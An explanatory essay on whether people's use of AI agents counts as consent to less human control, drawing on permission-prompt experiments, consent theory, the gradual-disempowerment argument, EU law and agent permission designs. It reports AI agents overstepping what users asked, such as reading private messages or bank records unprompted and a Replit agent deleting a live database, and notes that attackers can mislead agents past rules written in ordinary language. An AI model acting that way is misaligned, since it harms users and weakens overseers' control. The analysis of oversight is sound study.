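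People in the rules group approved each of the seven actions more often than people in the other groups. For example, 17 of the 23 who were asked to let the assistant read their private messages agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 who decided on every action. Part of that difference arose because ten participants had already forbidden access to private information and never saw the request. But this can't explain the whole result, because 60% of all overreaching actions in the rules group went ahead, however the request was settled, compared with 40% in the group that decided every time.

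Haste doesn't explain it either, since participants with rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, while those who decided every time spent about 8. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already done their part, or assumed any request that reached them must be within bounds. Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

### Wanting a say and committing to a rule

Yan interprets the popularity of "ask" as a sign that people want a say in what the assistant does but hesitate to decide in advance. They have good reason to hesitate, because a rule against spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. The few "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 11 actions they needed.

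Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category, and the answers suggest that most "ask" rules were sincere. In 53 of the 114 cases, the participant had given different answers to the two examples, so no fixed rule would have suited both. In another 51, the participant had wanted the assistant to ask in both. In the remaining ten, the participant had given the same firm answer twice, either "never" or "do it automatically", and then chose "ask". But only 22 cases overall began with two matching firm answers, so even people with firm views chose "ask" nearly half the time.

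Participants' use of the control they had kept is more troubling. The rules group received 56 prompts for actions very similar to ones the same participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. This is close to the comparison that research on stated concern needs, because it compares what people said with what the same people did within minutes, on nearly the same action. But it leaves out participants who followed through by writing a "never" rule, so it makes the group look less consistent than it was.

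The wording also differed. The earlier question described an assistant that "decides to look through your financial accounts, which you didn't ask it to open". The later prompt described the action, reading recent bank transactions, without mentioning that nobody had asked for it. To notice the overreach, participants had to remember what they had requested and compare it with the action. Some approvals may therefore reflect the missing reminder more than a change in what participants wanted.

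Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. A traveller may be glad that her assistant thought of insurance, and if she agrees to it when asked, she has exercised control. Nearly everyone in all three groups approved the call to the airport. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the first 100 submissions, so not everyone in it was randomly assigned. Among those first submissions, the gap between the rules group and the group that decided every time was slightly larger, at 25 points, but that comparison included only 16 people with rules.

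The four categories may have been too broad. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that offers narrower rules, such as letting an agent search one project folder but not the rest of the computer. Sixteen people tried both this system and an ordinary interface in which "always allow" covered everything a tool could do. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it had narrow limits and in 13.3% when it didn't. People seem willing to grant lasting permission when they can see what it covers.

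However, these were commitments to let the agent proceed, which also spared participants further prompts. Thirteen of the 16 said they normally used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Li and colleagues also had participants write prohibitions, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone, and the system correctly enforced 45 of 48. But writing prohibitions was part of the assignment, so we don't know how many people would have done it on their own. The researchers had also designed the system they were testing.

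Software could infer people's rules so that they don't have to write them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an assistant could share in various situations, and found each person's choices consistent enough for a model to predict them with 85% accuracy. But they also found that participants often gave assistants too much or too little access. A model trained on such choices would copy these mistakes. If it were trained on the choices of Yan's participants, for example, it would infer that they are happy to have their private messages read.

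### A switch that turned AI off

When Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive of Mozilla, he talked about bringing AI into its Firefox browser, and users reacted angrily even though the features were optional. Mozilla quickly released a switch that turns off some or all of them. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026), he reports that in the following months about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. People were more likely to turn off features that resembled generative AI, while most found translation useful.

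The protest may have come from a small, vocal minority, with nearly everyone else indifferent. Firefox users had a free control that worked immediately, and at least 96% of them did not use it. A far larger share of iPhone users used the old iPhone setting, which they also had to find for themselves.

But the history of the iPhone setting is also a reason for caution. The number of people who use a switch they have to look for doesn't show how many would choose it if asked. Many Firefox users may never have heard of the AI controls. Others had little to gain from them, since leaving an optional feature on hardly affects someone who never uses it. The switch also can't remove AI from the websites people visit or the software they use at work, so people who feel surrounded by AI might see little point in it. Mozilla could learn more by asking a random sample of users whether they want to keep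 or remove the AI features, with equally prominent buttons for each answer.

### When a little control is enough

Some Firefox users may have been content just to know that the switch was there. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found something similar in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which people predicted students' test scores and chose whether to rely on a statistical model that they knew to be imperfect. People were considerably more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference, so participants seemed to want some control without minding much how much they had.

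This finding was encouraging for forecasting, because the model predicted better than people did and small adjustments could do little harm. With an AI agent, however, control is supposed to let the user catch the agent's mistakes. If a nearly powerless control satisfies people as well as a real one does, a company could get them to accept an agent by offering a control that gives them little protection.

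Yan's results give some support to this worry. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and those with standing rules felt about as much in control as the others even though they had let through more overreach. Neither experiment shows that token control makes people stop demanding something better. Dietvorst and colleagues measured willingness to use a model, and Yan's participants each used only one design, so they had nothing to compare it with. But a company that judged its permission system by asking customers whether they felt in control would not have learned that standing rules protected them less.

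### How the rival explanations fare

The iPhone figures are strong evidence against plain indifference, but weaker evidence against the true-preference account. Refusing to be tracked had no downside that iPhone users could see. If the true-preference account is right, people should take control when it has no downside and give it up when it gets in their way, which is broadly what they did.

The same figures fit bounded rationality better than resignation. The old setting also withheld the identifier, but most people hadn't used it. The main change was that Apple put the question in front of them, and people who lack the time or knowledge to hunt for a setting can still tap a button. Resignation could explain why people put up with tracking and then refused it when asked, but only if they had assumed that no such setting existed or that it wouldn't work. Resignation fits Yan's experiment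 poorly, because every refusal visibly stopped the assistant.

The participants who saw all 18 prompts approved the least overreach, the opposite of what habituation predicts. An 11-minute study can't rule out habituation over weeks of use, but it does show that people can approve too much without first seeing a long run of prompts. Habit can also lead people to refuse, when either button lets them get on with what they were doing. In DeGiulio and colleagues' study, 66% of people whose phones already had Apple's prompt said they refused tracking often or always, and some may do so without reading it.

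Earned trust explains little here, since Yan's participants had never used the assistant before they let it read their messages. Bounded rationality is the best explanation overall, but only if people are limited by more than time. The standing rules cut the number of prompts by 40%, and participants spent slightly longer on each remaining prompt, yet they approved more overreach. They still had to work out whether they had asked for a plausible, helpful-sounding action, and having fewer prompts did not make that easier.

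## Whether using AI counts as consent to less human control

Suppose people keep using AI more while telling pollsters that they want humans to control it, and users of AI agents keep approving nearly every request. An AI company could argue that its customers have accepted less human control, despite what they say in surveys. Whether the company is right depends on why people approve the requests and whether their individual choices can settle a matter that affects everyone.

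### The case for treating use as consent

Competent adults decide for themselves what to buy, which risks to run and whose help to accept. Most chatbot users choose to use one, and a programmer who turns off her agent's permission prompts does so on purpose. Telling these people that they don't really want what they have chosen looks like paternalism, overriding someone's choice for her own good. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* gives a common argument against paternalism. People usually know their own goals and values better than anyone else does, so they do better overall by deciding for themselves, even if they sometimes choose badly.

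According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, asking patients for consent replaced an older medical ethos in which the doctor knew best. Regulators who dismiss AI users' choices because the choices look careless risk reviving a similar ethos.

This is a good argument against banning chatbots to protect the people who use them. But it assumes that choosing to use AI gives permission for what follows, and medical ethicists have long known that people can agree to something without giving such permission.

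### What makes consent valid

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) start from five conditions that writers on the subject usually list: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. They think the list is shaped too much by the concerns of doctors and courts. For example, a physician who needs a procedure she knows well could give informed consent without being told anything about it. They define informed consent as intentionally authorising an action, with substantial understanding and without being substantially controlled by others.

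A person who authorises an action takes on some responsibility for it, gives someone else the right to carry it out, and understands that she is doing both. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has not authorised the treatment. Faden and Beauchamp compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal.

They also distinguish authorisation from "effective" consent, which is any consent that satisfies an institution's rules. A hospital may accept a signature from a patient who never read the form. Clicking "approve" on a permission prompt is effective consent in this sense, because the agent runs the command whether or not the user read the prompt. A log of approvals therefore can't show how many were authorisations.

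The five explanations for why people approve have different implications for whether their consent is valid.

| Why she approves | Condition in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | None | She knows what she is giving up and prefers the benefit |
| Earned trust | None | She has good grounds for leaving the decision to the agent |
| Habituation | Understanding | She hasn't taken in what this request is for |
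| Resignation | Authorisation, and sometimes voluntariness | She submits because she thinks refusing is pointless |
| Bounded rationality | Understanding | She hasn't had the time or knowledge to grasp the risk |

Earned trust can count as consent even if the user no longer looks at individual requests. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could authorise a physician to make every decision about treatment. A programmer who has seen her agent work well for a year can give it similar freedom. Habituation is different because the user never decided to stop reading the requests. If she had decided early on to approve all requests of a certain type, her later inattention would matter much less.

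Resignation undermines voluntariness only if someone else controls the person's choice, for instance by removing the alternatives. But a user may be resigned because she wrongly believes that a privacy setting doesn't work. No one is controlling her choice, yet she is putting up with the loss of privacy rather than authorising it.

Whether bounded rationality invalidates consent is harder to judge, because consent requires only substantial understanding, not complete understanding. A programmer who knows the odds and skips checks that would take longer than the repairs has consented to the risk, even if she hasn't considered each command. Present bias doesn't clearly invalidate consent either, since a diner who regrets ordering dessert still gave the waiter permission to bring it. The programmer's consent is more doubtful if she has seen 100 harmless prompts and wrongly concluded that harmful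 ones don't exist.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand to give valid consent. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, points out that patients regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors have disclosed to them. If valid consent requires such understanding, malpractice is widespread. Some philosophers think patients must understand a treatment's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Others think patients need only a rudimentary grasp of what the doctor will do, provided that the doctor took reasonable steps to disclose the rest. On the second view, a habituated programmer who knows roughly what she is allowing may have given valid consent. But if the prompt names only a script, such as "setup.py", her consent could be invalid even on this view.

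Dougherty's own account also considers the conduct of whoever is asking for consent. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation because a sedative his doctor gave him has made him less worried about risk. The doctor had a duty to put the patient in a good position to decide, and can't justify operating with an agreement that resulted from breaching that duty. An AI company may be in a similar position if it knows that identical prompts dull users' attention and could easily improve them but doesn't. How similar depends on how much help the company owes its users, which is disputed. Dougherty adds that consent can fail even when the asker has done everything possible, if the person was still in too poor a position to decide. An AI company could therefore lack valid consent even if it had done nothing wrong.

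### Tacit consent and the man carried aboard asleep

Almost nobody has explicitly agreed to live in a society with less human control. If using AI counts as agreeing, the consent must be tacit, meaning people give it through their conduct. Political philosophers have argued about tacit consent for more than 300 years.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that no one can come under another's political power without consenting. Few people swear allegiance to a government, so Locke added that anyone who uses its territory, even by travelling on the highway, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. As Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8* explains, he could then say that people who choose to live in a society have consented to its taxes. An AI company could similarly argue that anyone who benefits from its products has consented to less human control over them.

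David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He wrote that we might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he would drown if he left. Staying is evidence of consent only when a person could reasonably leave.

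Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it, so it is reasonable to say that she accepts its ordinary terms while she uses it. An employee whose manager requires her to use AI is closer to Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Cancelling a subscription does not let anyone escape a society whose banks, employers and courts rely on AI. Using a chatbot can therefore be tacit consent to how the chatbot works without being consent to society's wider reliance on AI.

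Even Locke's theory does not fully support the company's position. He thought tacit consent obliges people to obey a government only while they use its territory, and that only an express promise makes someone a permanent member of a society. By the same reasoning, a user who stops using AI withdraws her tacit consent. If human control would be very hard to regain once lost, tacit consent cannot justify losing it.

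### When people stop wanting control

The people considered so far still want control. Objecting on people's behalf is harder if they gradually stop wanting it after years of using AI. American polls and Vance and colleagues' phone study don't show this happening yet, but it could, and a company could then say that nobody lacks anything they want.

The philosopher Jon Elster examined this kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available without the person intending it. He used the idea to criticise utilitarianism. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, the fox loses nothing when someone puts the grapes out of reach, because it no longer wants them. Elster did not object in the same way to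 people deliberately training themselves to want less, because they shape the preference themselves.

A resigned user who decides that she never cared about the control she couldn't have could end up like the fox. If she wants control again once she can have it, her indifference was probably only an adjustment to not having it. Elster suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, whereas preferences that come from learning tend to last. Someone who has lived in both the country and the city and prefers the city won't change her mind just because she is free to move back to the country.

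Unlike the fox, a programmer who loses interest in checking her agent after a thousand harmless prompts can still check whenever she likes. But her new preference may come from boredom rather than from good evidence that the agent is reliable. The philosopher John Christman's work on autonomy suggests distinguishing the two by asking whether she would accept the preference as her own if she knew how it had developed. She probably would if she had looked at a year of error reports, but probably not if she learned that the prompts had lulled her into approving dangerous commands.

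A critic could reply that few preferences would count for much if they all had to be formed for good reasons. People learn to like coffee because their friends drink it, and come to love a city they moved to only for a job. No one thinks they should go back to their earlier tastes. Many people would also now find a human lift operator odd. If future generations are content to supervise AI less, it isn't obvious why people's wishes in 2026 should override theirs, and insisting on the old wishes would be paternalism too.

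This reply is convincing for most changes of taste, including many changes in how closely people want to supervise routine work. It is less convincing when people can no longer act on a change of mind. Someone who gives up coffee can start drinking it again, but a programmer who hasn't read code for ten years may be unable to check her agent's work even if she wants to. The law professor Thomas Smith discusses this problem in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Smith supposes that a machine's advice is better than a person's own judgment, so following it is often rational. Over a career, these sound decisions may still erode the abilities that human control depends on. A preference formed by habit therefore deserves more deference when people could easily reverse its effects.

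### Why individual choices don't add up to a collective one

People can consent only to what is theirs to give up. Smith argues that someone deciding her own affairs may choose how much weight to give her own judgment. A judge, Smith argues, has less freedom to defer to a machine, because the people in court have a claim to a decision by an official who answers for it. Similarly, a programmer can accept a risk to her own files but needs her clients' permission before putting theirs at risk.

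The loss of human control could be a cost that everyone shares. Suppose a society has a million people, and using AI is worth $500 a year to each of them. Each person's use also weakens human control slightly, which costs society $800 in total. Since everyone shares that cost, the user bears less than a tenth of a cent of it. Anyone who gives up AI on her own therefore loses $500 and saves almost nothing. But if all million people use it, each gains $500 and loses $800 from everyone's use, so each is $300 worse off than if no one had used it.

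More generally, let N be the number of people, b the benefit to each user and C the total cost that one person's use imposes on society. Each person does better by using AI if b > C/N, whatever the others do. Everyone using it is worse for them all than no one using it if C > b. Both are true whenever

b < C < N × b.

In that range, a person can use AI and vote to restrict it without contradicting herself, just as a driver can sit in traffic and vote for a congestion charge. Her use shows that she is better off with AI given what everyone else is doing. Voting lets her choose among rules for everyone, which she can't do by choosing among products.

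The numbers are invented, and the argument doesn't show that restrictions would be wise. If each person's use cost society only $300, everyone would be $200 better off with AI, and a ban would harm them all. A person also gives up almost as little by voting for a restriction as by asking for one in a survey, because a single vote rarely decides an election. But a vote, unlike a decision to use a chatbot, at least concerns a rule for the whole society.

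### From small delegations to lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how the shared harm could become catastrophic. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Because people can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, they have influence beyond their votes and purchases.

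AI could gradually do more of the work people now do. Each company or government department that delegates a task to AI may benefit, and those that refuse may fall behind competitors. But as institutions need people less, people have less leverage over them. For example, a strike threatens a state less if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. Citizens may still vote, but they may rely on AI to understand the issues, and officials may rely on it to decide what is possible.

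These losses could also reinforce one another. Wealth affects politics and culture, which affect who becomes wealthy, so people who have lost influence over the economy may find it harder to use politics to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe, even without a hostile AI or a single dramatic advance. This could happen without anyone agreeing to it, because each person agrees, at most, to delegate a few tasks.

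One objection is that AI has displaced people more slowly than the theory might predict. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in a lecture at Harvard that people who expect AI to displace humans would once have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment from systems as capable as today's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball also acknowledged this could change if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones. The delay is some evidence that institutions adapt slowly, but weaker evidence that people will keep their influence once AI can replace most of their work.

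*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that both assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who want human control could restrict AI while their votes still matter, and a slow process gives them time to notice. But a slow process may never produce an obvious moment to say no, which is also a problem for a user who sees one harmless prompt after another.

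People might also keep their influence through AI systems that serve them faithfully, as shareholders influence a company without working there. This is a serious objection to the leverage argument, which assumes that what replaces human workers won't represent human interests. But shareholders rely on courts and governments to enforce their rights, and if those institutions no longer depended on people, faithful personal agents might not be enough. The leverage argument is mainly about incentives, and nobody has yet measured how much influence people lose when they delegate a given amount of work. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data, as well as regulation and international coordination.

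### The public argument of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Ball had published a version of the Harvard lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a personal essay that doesn't necessarily represent OpenAI's views. The title refers to the belief that machines will inevitably take over running society, which Ball thinks is common in the industry and strongly rejects. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity but says, "It's not my preferred outcome." This person is clearly resigned to the outcome, despite having more influence over it than almost any user.

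The dispute became more personal on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people should prefer if statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

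Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn some "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

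Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, but has mixed views about letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought society might need to slow some uses of AI to limit job losses, or to stop AI from building its successors with too little supervision. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But Amodei did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free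 will to AI*), and Axios stood by its report.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) suggests that the two sides may be closer than they sound. Altman and Amodei have both called handing society over to AI a "terrible idea", and both run companies that sell increasingly autonomous agents. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks fits the theory of consent fairly well, since a passenger can authorise a car to drive her without authorising anyone to rule her. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, delegating enough tasks could eventually change who governs, even if people validly consented to each one. Altman's position has the same problem as long as OpenAI's agents keep taking over more of people's work.

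In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman would let those limits rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. The same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both proposals would restrict developers regardless of what individual users approve.

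## How oversight can work when users approve without looking

Unlike the limits Altman and Amodei proposed, many existing protections depend on users paying attention. European law lets people consent to how companies use their data, and it will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Both protections are weak if people click without looking, a problem Europe has long had with cookie banners.

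### What European law asks of individuals

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in effect since 2018, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company has to provide the information, but it doesn't have to check that anyone read it.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing her a loan. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the person's express consent as one exception. Even if she consents, she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

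A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, because EU guidelines cited by Burns Media don't count rubber-stamping as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. Bank employees made the final decisions on loans, but SCHUFA's score determined almost all of them, so the court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. European law is therefore already stricter about bank clerks who approve without looking than about customers who click "I agree" without reading.

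*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

These requirements don't apply yet. The current dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards in 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay provided more time but didn't fix the Act's underlying faults.

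Article 14 also won't cover most people who approve an AI agent's requests. The European Commission estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and an ordinary programming agent or travel assistant is unlikely to be one of them. The Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems don't apply to people who use AI for personal purposes.

Even where Article 14 applies, its clause on automation bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that companies may think they can comply by telling overseers that the bias exists. Knowing about it may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency even among experts. The clause also applies to the company that supplies the system, but the organisation that uses the system controls some causes of the bias, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier think the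 law should require measures that reduce the bias.

They also expect the clause to be hard to enforce. A single bad approval proves little, because careful people make mistakes too. A court would probably need expert evidence about many decisions, such as time stamps showing that an overseer approved requests faster than anyone could read them. For some decisions, such as whether a shortlist of job applicants is fair, people may not agree on the right answer.

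### What happened with cookie banners

Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a website generally needs consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, unless the service can't work without doing so. That consent must meet the GDPR's standard. According to Gimii's *Cookie banners*, refusing must be as simple and as visible as accepting.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In a field experiment with 40 people, they found that moving the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

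Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested different cookie banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). People were more likely to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each type of cookie separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 1 in 1,000 visitors would consent to third-party tracking if banners asked about each purpose and left every box unticked.

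Few people will tick a row of boxes to get something they hardly think about, and few will search for a hidden refusal button, so both designs mainly record how much effort visitors were willing to make. The result therefore doesn't show that 999 in 1,000 people object to tracking. The campaign group noyb claims in *Kill the Cookie Banner!* that up to 90% of people click "yes" although only about 3% want to be tracked, but it is hard to infer the true level of support from any banner.

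In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform, partly to "limit consent fatigue" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The reform would have let people set a preference once in their browser and required websites to respect it. It would also have made sites wait six months after a refusal before asking again.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a weaker version on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council dropped the browser signal and cut the wait to four months. The Council still required that people be able to refuse with one click, and it listed six purposes that need no consent, including security and anonymous visitor counts. Tracking people across websites would still require consent.

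Nothing has changed for users yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February 2027. If the Council's version became law, member states would then have two years to write it into national law.

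Suppose someone refuses tracking on 50 websites that she visits all year. If the sites had to wait four months before asking again, they could ask her up to 150 more times a year. With a six-month wait, they could ask up to 100 times. A browser signal could spare her nearly all of these requests. The Council's exemptions would remove some banners, but she would still have to repeat her refusal wherever banners remained.

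A single answer for all sites works for cookies because requests to track people are similar across sites. An AI agent's requests vary more, and in Yan's experiment, blanket rules also blocked actions that people needed.

### When approval protects the system instead of the user

A weak safeguard can do harm if it makes a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used to assess defendants or benefit claims.

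Green first objects that people can't do what these policies require of them. Research suggests that they often follow bad advice from an algorithm and override good advice. He also argues that the promise of human oversight still makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise struggle to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

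Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

Even poor oversight may catch some errors and give people someone to appeal to. That is a good reason to keep a human involved, but it doesn't justify using a system that would be unacceptable without one. If AI companies had to meet Green's standard, those relying on permission prompts would need evidence that users catch harmful requests. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, so asking users to approve each action would probably not meet the standard.

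Solove takes a similar view of consent in *Murky Consent* (2024). American companies often post a privacy notice and treat continued use as agreement, while European companies need a clear "yes". Solove doubts that people can manage their own privacy, and he thinks this consent is mostly a fiction in both places. He would let companies keep asking for it, but it would give them only a limited licence, which regulators could overturn.

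Companies relying on murky consent would owe people four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect their reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them and not to expose them to unreasonable risk. Suppose a programmer approves an agent's request to run "setup.py", and the script uploads her private files. Under ordinary consent, the company could point out that she approved the script. If the same duties applied to agents, her click would allow the agent to install the program she wanted, but the company would still have to answer for the upload.

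The drawback is uncertainty, because courts would have to decide what counts as loyalty or an unreasonable risk. Cautious companies might then stop offering risky options even to people who understand them. But users who approve without looking would still have some protection, which a clearer notice or a second confirmation button can't guarantee.

### Matching remedies to causes

A remedy for one cause of careless approval may do nothing for another. If habituation is the cause, fewer prompts should help. If the estimate from Vance and colleagues' phone experiment still held with half as many warnings, students would end up rejecting nearly three quarters of the risky apps instead of about half. Changing the warnings' appearance also slowed the decline in rejections. However, Yan's participants approved more overreach when standing rules reduced the number of prompts, so fewer prompts are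 not enough by themselves.

Organisations could also rotate reviewers, since attention partly recovers after a break, though the evidence is indirect because the phone study tested breaks, not rotation. Adding a second reviewer could still leave most dangerous requests undetected. If two people each catch 14% of them, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.86², or 26%. If both are tired or trust the same agent, they will probably catch fewer.

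Planted tests have better support. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage to test their screeners. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people searching images missed far more targets when targets were rare. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped them stay alert when targets became rare again. Looking for a knife in an image is different from judging a command, so the method still needs testing on agents' requests. Planted requests would also let an organisation measure what share of bad requests its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from approval rates.

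People who are resigned to having little control need an effective way to refuse. The best evidence is Apple's tracking prompt, which let people refuse tracking with one tap and sharply reduced it. An AI company could similarly let people turn off an AI feature without losing the rest of the product.

Employees often can't get such an alternative on their own. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios can't require screenwriters to use AI. A writer who refused alone might have lost the job. The contract is evidence that workers can win a right to refuse by bargaining together, but we can't tell from it how many will refuse or whether those who use AI will supervise it any better.

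People with too little time or knowledge to review what they approve need protection that works even if they do nothing. The cookie experiments are good evidence that defaults and button placement affect what people accept. A safe default for an agent might limit it to a copy of one project folder, so that a programmer who never opens the settings can't lose the original files.

A duty of loyalty would require the company to choose defaults that serve users' interests, which matters because users may never examine them. There is no comparable evidence on whether such a duty would make AI agents safer. The closest precedent in the research on security advice is bank refunds for online fraud. These refunds may make customers less careful, as Herley noted, but they also give banks a reason to prevent fraud.

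If users check less because they trust the agent, they need to know how reliable it is, and their own experience is too limited to tell them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions are harmful, someone would have to see about 3,000 actions in a row without a harmful one, since

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A programmer would need to examine about 30,000 cases to establish a rate below 1 in 10,000. That is too many for one programmer, but an independent tester could do it. Even then, Barron and Ursino's work suggests that people may give a known risk too little weight.

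### The permission designs in use

Companies can combine several ways of controlling an agent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) counted the designs in 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026, but did not count approval of plans separately.

| Design | What the user does | Systems using it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
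| Approval per action | Judges each request | 15 | Users stop reading |
| Approval of a plan | Reviews the plan before work starts | Not counted | Later actions may depart from the plan |
| Standing rules | Sets rules in advance | 14 | Rules are hard to write well |
| Restricted environment | Limits which files and networks the agent can reach | 16 | Limits tend to widen, and useful work may need more access |
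| Automated review of intent | Little, unless the check blocks something | 0 | The check can miss harm |

Approving each action gives an attentive user the most control. But Wang and colleagues note that one request, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of prompts. Approving a plan instead takes one decision, at a natural pause. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but that doesn't show that plan review prevents more harm. A plan to "clean up the database" may also leave out the command that will delete the database.

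Software can easily enforce a precise standing rule, such as one that lets the agent read a single folder, but writing a complete set of rules is much harder. Wang and colleagues cite a system that generated rules automatically but produced only about 71% of those needed. Many products instead let users write rules in ordinary language. The agent has to interpret and obey these rules itself, so an attacker who misleads the agent may get past them.

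A restricted environment is the only one of these designs that can protect people when the user, the agent and the automated check all make the same mistake. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if the user approves the deletion. But the restrictions have to be set correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database. They trace it to settings that gave the agent access to live systems during development work. Users can also gradually weaken restrictions by clicking "always allow", and few products tighten them again.

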